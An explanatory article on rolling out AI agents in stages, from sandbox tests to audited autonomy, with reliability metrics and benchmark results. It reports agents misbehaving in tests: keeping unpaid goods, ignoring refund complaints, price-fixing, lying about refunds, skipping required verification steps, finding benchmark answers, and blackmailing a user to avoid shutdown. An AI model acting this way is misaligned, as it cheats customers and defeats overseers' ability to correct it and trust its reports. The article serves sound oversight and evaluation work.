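# Graduated deployment of AI agents: widening access and authority in measured stages

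## What graduated deployment is

Graduated deployment means putting an AI agent to work in steps. The agent starts on low-risk tasks under close supervision, and its owner gives it more users, tasks or permissions only after it meets measured targets set in advance. AI laboratories, makers of coding tools, ordinary businesses and driverless-car companies all use some version of it.

A customer-service agent at an online shop illustrates the need for graduated deployment. The agent is a language model connected to the shop's order records and payment system. When a customer complains about a late or broken parcel, it can look up the order, check it against the returns policy and issue a refund. The owner has to decide how much of that to allow. With read-only access, the agent finds the order and drafts a reply, but staff still have to issue every refund, so the shop saves little work. With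 full access, the agent issues refunds on its own, and the shop can lose money to a misread policy or a plausible fraudster before anyone checks. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, says most teams pick one of these two extremes, though it gives no figures. It uses the term "trust gap" for the difference between what an agent could do and what its operator trusts it to do. Graduated deployment allows options between the extremes, such as letting the agent pay small refunds itself while a person approves large ones.

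An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or issuing payments. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to act without user involvement". On this view, autonomy is a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job.

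A stage is a defined combination of users, tasks, permissions and supervision under which an agent runs. A gate is the decision point between two stages, together with the evidence the agent needs to pass it. Promotion moves an agent to a stage with more authority, and demotion moves it back to one with less.

### Access and authority

The shop owner can widen the deployment by expanding access (who may use the system) or authority (what the system may do). Access might grow from a few staff testers to one customer in a hundred, then to everybody. Authority might grow from reading orders to drafting refunds, then to paying $20, paying $500, and closing accounts. Wider access creates more opportunities for the same mistakes, while wider authority makes new kinds of mistakes possible.

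Graduated deployment of a chatbot that only answers questions is mostly a matter of access, because a person usually reads the answer before acting on it. An agent's errors are themselves actions. If the shop's agent sends a customer the wrong delivery date, a second email corrects the mistake. If it pays a thief, the money may be gone, and if it deletes a customer's account, recovery depends on whether someone kept a backup. Checking the agent's work afterwards catches such errors too late, which is why the AWS design runs some of its checks before the action and records the state at that point.

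Authority has two parts, and one can be raised without the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. In its example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The shop owner could likewise let the agent propose refunds of any size but not pay them, or let it issue $5 vouchers all night unsupervised.

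A single decision about permissions also works poorly for agents because their behavior can change. Ordinary access control sets permissions once, when an administrator creates the account, and assumes the account holder will keep behaving in much the same way. AWS argues that a language-model agent breaks this assumption, since the same agent can be accurate one day and make things up the next after a change to its prompt or an update to its underlying model. An agent whose model has been replaced is more like a new hire with the old clerk's keys than the same clerk with a new returns policy. Its track record belongs to the earlier version, so the owner has to decide how much of that record still counts.

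### Where the idea comes from

Drug testing is the best-known example of staged exposure. *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), generally divides the testing of a new drug in humans into three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to some 20 to 80 people under close monitoring to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they test whether it works against a particular condition in no more than several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they give it to several hundred to several thousand people to gather the evidence needed to weigh benefit against risk. Raising the dose in Phase 1 is the closest parallel to raising an agent's authority, while much of the expansion in the later phases is in access.

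A drug that passes one of these gates often fails the next. According to *Step 3*, a guide for patients from the US drug regulator, the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, about 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that start Phase 1 get through all three. Drugs fail at later phases partly because each phase tests something different, and partly because, as the FDA notes, smaller studies can miss less common side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 80 volunteers, and about a 95% chance among 3,000.

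Software engineers call their version canarying, after the canaries that miners carried underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, uses the term for releasing a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. A small share of real traffic goes to the new version, the rest stays on the old one, and engineers compare the two. They use real traffic because test environments never quite match the real service, so some defects will get through testing. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and engineers can withdraw the release before it reaches everyone.

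That calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to traffic, which is reasonable when the damage is a page that fails to load. The assumption is much worse for an agent that can delete records, because a single bad action inside the 5% may do more damage than everything else combined. A canary also has to be representative, according to Google's chapter. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a release that looks healthy in a canary at a quiet hour can fail at a busy one.

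Staged release came to wide attention in AI in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that had no tools and could only write text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 14 February. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

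In May OpenAI named the policy "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each release to study the model and its effects. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter model in February, a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The purpose was to use findings from the smaller models to guide decisions about the larger ones, and a gate for an agent relies on the same inference.

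OpenAI set no fixed threshold for moving from one release to the next. The considerations it listed for the May decision included how easily people could get coherent text out of each size of model, how soon others would build the same thing, and what evidence of use it could find. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million model, might still change its plan to release the largest. By November, partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although other partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

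The stages had established less than the clean record suggests. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that the most skilled groups, such as those working for states, were the hardest to observe. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as generated text grew more reliable and coherent, so the lack of observed misuse of a weaker model was limited evidence about a stronger one. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so it did not control the timetable alone. The delay did allow time for outside research.

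The stages also could not be reversed, because nobody can recall a model once its weights (the trained parameters) are public. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the launch. An agent's owner has more control and can withdraw a permission, but cannot always undo what the agent has already done with it.

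### Performance, alignment and trust

The evidence at an agent's gate may concern its performance, its alignment or people's trust in it, and owners easily confuse the three. Performance is how well the agent does the job. It includes reliability, or how consistently the agent succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions. Alignment is how far the agent pursues what its users and developer intend and respects the limits they set. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the agent, which may be higher or lower than its reliability warrants.

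Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, has produced clear cases of agents performing well while being misaligned. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, the second-best result of any model. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for, which raises the score because goods that cost nothing sell at a better margin.

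In another run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 in the summer while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechRepublic adds that a simulation does not prove the model would behave this way in a live business. The task tells each model to make as much money as it can, so some of the misconduct may come from a poorly specified goal. But real owners also set bad goals, and an owner who judged the agent by its earnings would have given it more authority.

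*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* reports the reverse case. Several earlier Claude models had set up price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8 engaged only in the price-fixing, and less often, but it was less successful at running the business.

Trust can run ahead of both. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (May 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an agent named Mona had a lease, a budget and full operational authority. The headline's verdict came after only two weeks of trading, but it might persuade a shop owner to hand over the till. At the end of November, Andon Labs ran a larger trial with real money, in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*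 (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money, and that the model with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists worse outcomes, such as a printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. The trial does not show that Mona failed, because new businesses often lose money in their first three days and these were different ventures from a café. It does show that two good weeks are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to run a business. Trust can also lag behind. An owner who keeps a dependable agent on read-only access pays staff for work the agent could do.

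### From low stakes to high stakes

Each time an owner promotes an agent, they are using its behaviour at low stakes to predict its behaviour at higher stakes. For example, an owner who has watched an agent handle $20 refunds has to infer how it will handle $2,000 ones. That inference may be wrong, because an agent that behaves well at low stakes may not do so at high stakes.

For many faults, an agent's record on small refunds is evidence of how it will handle large ones, provided the record is long enough for the rarer errors to show up. An agent that miscounts the days in the returns window will do so whatever the price of the goods, and it is cheaper to find this out on a pair of socks than on a television.

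Larger refunds also attract more determined fraudsters, so the agent receives messages that nobody bothered to write for $20. If an employee corrected the agent's mistakes at the first stage, the good record was partly the employee's work, and the agent loses that help when it is promoted.

The agent's own conduct may also depend on the situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes settings. Their work from the previous year included test scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers constructed those scenarios, and case studies of this kind show that a failure can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. They still matter for the shop owner's prediction, because a month of $20 refunds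 gives an agent no occasion for blackmail or sabotage. The record would look equally clean whether or not the agent was capable of either.

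## Dividing the work into stages

Before the agent runs, its owner can list the actions it might take and rank them by the harm a mistake would do. The ranking depends mainly on how bad the worst error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people or systems it would affect, and how soon somebody would notice. The owner then uses the ranking to decide how much supervision each action starts with and how far to ever relax that supervision.

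### Ranking actions by risk

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organization. Some changes become harder to undo once other people act on them. The shop's agent can correct a wrong stock count in a second, but if the warehouse has already ordered 500 kettles because of the error, correcting the count won't cancel the order.

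Detecting errors quickly matters because agents repeat their mistakes. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly pays a $20 refund ten times a day. The shop loses $200 if someone notices the first evening, and about $6,000 if nobody looks until the end of the month.

IMDA also considers how likely an error is. Errors are more likely when the task is complex, when the agent chooses its own steps and when it reads untrusted material from the web. An owner can only roughly estimate this likelihood in advance, and the stages exist partly to measure it, so it is safer to rank actions first by how much harm a mistake would do.

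Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company and a case study in IMDA's guidance, scored every type of internal IT request before an agent took over the work. It scored them on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, were rated low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent closes them without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems.

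I would be wary of that lowest tier if an impostor could reach it.

An administrator can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but nobody can undo the disclosure of files the recipient has already read. Only the person who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample of these requests every two weeks. If Dayos had also asked how soon it would notice an error, it might have put some of these requests in a higher tier.

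Each type of action is ranked separately because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous things. The World Economic Forum's guide for companies, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), points out that the same agent poses very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, change records, export data or move money. A single rank for the shop's agent would either make staff approve every order look-up or let the agent delete accounts unsupervised. Osmani (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, saying that an engineer may use several levels of autonomy in one day and should ask which level each task deserves.

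Action types have to be narrow enough to be useful. "Issue a refund" is too broad because it covers both a $5 refund and a $5,000 one. Low-risk actions can also combine into a high-risk one. For example, an agent allowed to change delivery addresses and send replacements can send a new television to a thief, so the owner should rank the two actions as a pair.

### From offline tests to later audit

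An action usually moves through five stages: offline tests, shadow mode, proposals that a person approves, automatic execution within low limits, and wide authority with audits afterward.

In offline tests, the agent works on past or invented cases in a sandbox, a copy of the systems with no connection to the real ones. People write the cases, decide what counts as a right answer and study the failures. The owner can reproduce the scores, and the tests can include situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tested an agent they had trained to run a small satellite. It could charge the batteries, shed momentum from the wheels that turn the satellite, or drift. They mapped its choices across combinations of battery charge and wheel speed, and at first the choices looked random even in obvious cases.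 After they made the training harder, the agent chose to drift whatever the readings were.

A correct answer does not prove that the agent did the work. *One Step at a Time* (2026) examined agents on a benchmark modelled on banks' customer identity checks. Each agent reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools. Likewise, a refund agent that never opened the order would be right whenever the customer was honest. Testers can catch this by grading the steps as well as the answer, but they still test only the cases they thought of. Sandboxes also lack much of what happens in live work, which, according to the World Economic Forum, includes tool failures, partial information and users who change their behaviour.

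In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs instead of invented cases. Staff carry on as before, and a log records what the agent would have done. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers ran a model for six months on 1,052 admissions, stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them, and compared them with what happened to the patients. Hiding the output protects patients. It also protects the comparison, because the shop's clerks might copy the agent's proposals if they saw them, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the proposals were right.

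Live inputs can expose faults in the systems around the agent. After the satellite's launch, Whitney and Melville found that wheel speeds were arriving in the wrong columns of the agent's data, and that some units differed from those in the simulation. The agent had no command authority, so these faults could not endanger the satellite. The researchers also learned that a shadow log must include the satellite's readings. They had removed these to fit a limit on transmissions, so they could not reliably match the agent's choices to the conditions behind them.

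Shadow mode cannot show how the world responds to the agent's actions. This matters little when a model predicts the length of a hospital stay, because the prediction doesn't affect when the patient goes home. But suppose the shop's agent would have refused a refund that the clerk paid. The customer leaves satisfied, and nobody learns whether they would have responded to a refusal with better evidence, a bank dispute or silence. The later steps in the agent's plan can't be tested either, because they depend on that response. The log measures the agent's agreement with the clerk, who may have been wrong.

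In medicine, *AI as an intervention* similarly recommends silent trials to measure a model's behaviour under real conditions, and prospective trials, especially randomized ones, to measure its effect on patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that silent evaluation is a useful step before live use but has no standard form. A claim that an agent "passed shadow mode" therefore means little without the trial's length, mix of cases and standard of comparison.

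At the approval stage, the agent prepares each action and a person approves, edits or rejects it. Approved actions take effect, so the owner gets the first evidence of how customers react. Edits are especially useful because they show where the agent went wrong, such as when a clerk cuts a proposed refund from $40 to $25.

This stage cannot measure how well the agent would perform alone. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 are wrong, and the clerk catches 40. Only 10 wrong refunds are paid, or 1% of those proposed, but without the clerk all 50 would be paid, or 5%. If a tired clerk caught only five, the rejection rate would fall from 4% to 0.5%, and the agent would look better than it is. IMDA therefore treats a low override rate and very quick approvals as possible signs of rubber-stamping.

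Next, the agent carries out low-risk actions without asking, while people handle the exceptions and check a sample of its work. The owner can now see how the agent works unaided and what results, such as repeat complaints and refunds that staff have to reverse. Some errors take weeks to surface, though, and the record doesn't cover actions the agent wasn't allowed to take.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, faced that gap when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first it gave them only to its own developers, for lower-risk systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. According to IMDA, this phase revealed problems with network settings and the burden of constant approvals. It could not show how safely the agents would use outside tools. GovTech tried those connections separately, through a sandbox and a list of approved servers, and had testers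 attack the safeguards. Its second phase extends access to developers at other agencies, and later to contractors.

With wide authority, the agent does most of the job, and people audit its work afterwards, investigate alerts and stop it if necessary. Rare errors are more likely to appear because the agent handles more work, but an audit finds harm only after it has happened, and only if the auditor recognizes it. Once clerks no longer decide refunds, the shop also loses the human decisions it used for comparison, and IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills when agents take over their tasks. The shop could preserve both the comparison and the skills by keeping a small random share of complaints for clerks.

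Some actions may never reach this stage. Dayos still keeps the riskiest 10% of its requests away from the agent, and will reconsider individual ones only as safeguards improve.

### Scales of autonomy

Published scales of autonomy mostly describe how an agent and a person divide the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels named after the user's role and illustrates them all with the same request for a research report.

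1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on demand, for instance by summarizing a page.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take over the agent's tasks at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
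4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires approval.
5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay supports its claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability by keeping the model, tools and surroundings the same in all five versions. Developers can set autonomy separately, but how much they should give an agent still depends on its capability, because a weak agent makes more mistakes when nobody is there to help.

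The essay's proposed test does not fully separate the two either. In an "assisted evaluation", a tester first runs the agent without help and rates it at the observer level if it reaches a set score. If it falls short, the tester adds help one level at a time until it succeeds. The test measures the least help the agent needs, so a clumsy agent and a capable one built to wait for approval could receive the same rating.

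IMDA adapts these roles into a four-level scale, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. It adds a second scale for what the agent can reach and change, which is close to what Feng and colleagues call agency. The second scale makes IMDA's version more useful for designing stages, because the user is an "approver" whether the agent asks to send a $5 voucher or to close an account.

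Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would also run private tests. A new tool or a new setting could invalidate the certificate, though minor changes might get a quicker review.

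Such a certificate would help a company that has to work with someone else's agent. It would be less useful for judging danger. The essay partly acknowledges this, noting that if a user can enable an approver-level agent to do something harmful with one simple approval, the risk is close to that of an agent that needs no approval. "No higher" is also hard to prove by testing, because an agent that asked permission in every test may not ask next time, unless something other than the agent stops it from going ahead.

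### Limits outside the model

Each stage's limits should be enforced by the software that carries out an agent's tool requests. A language model cannot pay anyone by itself. It can only produce a request for a payment, which separate software then handles. That software can check which agent sent the request, which tool it names and the amount, and then run the request, hold it for a person to review or refuse it.

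If the shop instead wrote "never refund more than $20" in the agent's instructions, a persuasive customer might talk the agent out of the rule, or the agent might misread it. If the payment service rejects anything over $20 from the agent's account, a customer who fools the agent still can't get a $500 refund. IMDA recommends this kind of control in preference to prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions.

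*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides rules into hard and soft ones. When an action breaks a hard rule, the system blocks it or sends it to a person. Examples include a payment above a threshold or an email to an outsider who is not on a trusted list. Breaking a soft rule raises a warning, which the system can weigh together with a language model's reading of the context. Soft rules cover more situations but bring back some of the uncertainty that hard rules remove. Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in live use.

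IMDA's guidance describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets hard limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the caps on expense claims and the total bank transfer. Isolated hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any it doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so it can't be tricked into revealing the real data.

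Owners also need to check that the limits work. The World Economic Forum asks companies to test that they can pause the agent and revoke its access, and not to rely solely on another AI system to guard any critical boundary. IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before launch, and blocking actions by default when no human is available to approve them. Limits are easiest to enforce on narrow tools, because an agent that can move money only through a "pay refund" tool has one route to control, while an agent that operates a whole computer may find several.

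### The refund agent, stage by stage

The table below takes the shop's agent through the five stages. The amounts are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limit in the payment service | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Decide 500 old complaints in a sandbox | No access to real money | Grade each decision and the steps behind it |
| Shadow mode | Read live complaints and orders, and log the refund it would pay | No payments | Decide every complaint without seeing the log |
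| Approved proposals | Draft replies and propose refunds of up to $500 | Pays only after an employee approves | Approve, edit or reject each proposal |
| Automatic low-risk refunds | Pay up to $20 alone, and propose refunds of up to $500 | $20 an order and $400 a day without approval | Approve larger refunds, decide all refusals and check a weekly sample |
| Wide authority with audit | Pay up to $500 alone and refuse claims | $500 an order and $5,000 a day | Audit daily, hear appeals and decide anything larger |

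The daily caps matter as much as the cap on each refund. Without a daily cap, a fraudster who found a trick that worked at $20 could use it 500 times and collect $10,000. The cap limits the shop's loss from wrongful payments to the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. At the fourth stage, that is $2,800 between weekly checks. At the fifth, it would be $35,000 if the checks stayed weekly, so the audit becomes daily when the limit rises.

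During the fourth stage, the shop also gathers evidence for the fifth. The agent pays small refunds alone but still proposes larger ones for approval, so the shop can see how it handles a $300 claim before letting it pay one without approval. However, a clerk is still reviewing the larger claims when the shop gathers this evidence. The shop could make the move to the fifth stage more gradual by raising the automatic limit to $50 and then $150 before going to $500.

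Payment caps do not protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, because the agent could refuse every claim without reaching them. Staff therefore decide all refusals until the last stage. From then on, customers can appeal the agent's refusals to a person.

Other actions follow their own schedules. Because looking up an order changes nothing, the agent could do it unsupervised while its refunds still needed approval, as long as it can open only the order the customer is asking about. Closing an account would need an employee's approval even at the last stage, since the shop may not be able to restore what the agent deletes.

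## Performance: measuring reliability and how much evidence it takes

Before the shop moves its agent down a row of that table, it needs evidence that the agent does the job well enough. Two agents can settle the same share of test complaints correctly but fail in very different ways, so averages like this, which owners usually rely on, are a poor basis for the decision.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen language models on 555 simulated business tasks in nine fields, including retail, travel and customer support. Two models tied for last place, each completing 64.3% of the tasks. One of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, completed 81% of the retail tasks but only 32% of the customer-support tasks. The other, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, completed 74% and 42%. All sixteen models did worse on customer support than on the whole set, so an owner who chose a customer-support agent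 by its overall score would have overestimated it.

The score also depends on what the testers check. In one run, an agent processed a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it took the required actions in the required order. The testers caught the error only because they also checked the customer's loyalty points and found 310 instead of 155. Across the sixteen models, 650 runs ended with an acceptable reply but failed the full set of checks.

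An average also doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tenth of complaints from one that has a 10% chance of failing on any complaint. If the first agent's failures all involve gift cards, the shop can send gift-card complaints to staff and let the agent handle the rest. The shop can't do this with the second agent, because it could fail on any complaint.

### Four dimensions of reliability

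In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose measuring these differences directly. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each of their twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For the main metric, testers run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

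Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Testers divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. If the shop's agent normally settles 80% of complaints, but only 72% when customers word the same complaints differently, it scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues test rewording, technical faults such as a tool that stops responding, and harmless changes to the data, such as a new date format.

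An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. The main metric uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The agent states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, the outcome *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the metric is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². At a confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

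A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination means it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that settles 70% of complaints and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which refunds to check.

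Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters. The safety score can also hide them, because one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks gives the same 0.99 as four low-severity ones. The shop should therefore look at the number of violations at each level of severity.

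Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used its airline tasks, which include refunds and cancellations. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

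Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, gives two agents the same reliability score of 0.84, though one has 66.5% accuracy and the other 79.1%. Most models performed well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the testers merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

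On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. For most models, stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating successes from failures. If the shop told such an agent to pass claims it was unsure about to a clerk, the clerk would receive a nearly random sample of claims.

These results come from a small set of customer-service tasks, and a language model can misjudge a violation. The Princeton team also had to block several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file that stored the answers with the questions and copies of the answers on public websites. The shop could have a similar problem when it tests its agent on old complaints. If the order record still shows the refund a clerk paid, the agent can copy it.

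Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they promote an agent from a sandboxed pilot to live work. They also argue that the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the suggestions before using them. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. For the shop, the same agent could be good enough to propose refunds but not to pay them. The required score at a gate should therefore depend on how much supervision remains after promotion.

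### Getting it right every time

Tests of models from late 2026 still show large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions cover 136 problems, with four versions of each. Kelly and colleagues asked every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer correctly 16 times in a row, four times on each version. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure.

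Small differences between models on a single try grew over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was behind GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points over 16 tries. On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The shop should measure its clerks' error rate before deciding what to require of the agent. It should be especially careful with photographs of damaged goods, because errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the models'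 wrong answers.

The gap is wider on longer business tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated workflows, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times each. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of each auditing task.

| Test | Model | Success on one try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, easy questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (16 tries) |
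| Kelly and colleagues, easy questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% (16 tries) |
| Banerjee and colleagues, business tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3 tries) |
| Li and colleagues, business workflows | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| Li and colleagues, business workflows | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 tries) |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 tries) |
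| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 tries) |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% (8 tries) |

On the auditing tasks, GPT-6 Astra comfortably beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single try but lost to it over eight tries. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar reversal in coding tests. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a programmer can run an agent several times and pick the best result, Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice. A refund agent usually gets one attempt, so success on every try matters more.

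A single run can't show how consistently an agent succeeds. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but passed only 12 of them every time. The shop should run each test complaint several times, particularly when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

More capable models are sometimes much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults. Agents using Luna were inconsistent on 32% to 36% of cases, solving them in one or two of three tries. Agents using Sol were inconsistent on 7% to 8%. Upgrading the model may fix an inconsistent agent, but only repeating the tests will show whether it has.

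### How errors compound

Even a simple refund takes several steps, from finding the order to writing the reply. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps. It completes the whole task only about 36% of the time. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps, failing at only about one in 2,000.

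An agent can do better than this formula suggests if it notices and corrects its own mistakes. If it corrects a share *r* of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 95% and *r* at 80%, the rate rises to 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. But this works only for mistakes the agent can undo, such as a wrong amount it notices before paying.

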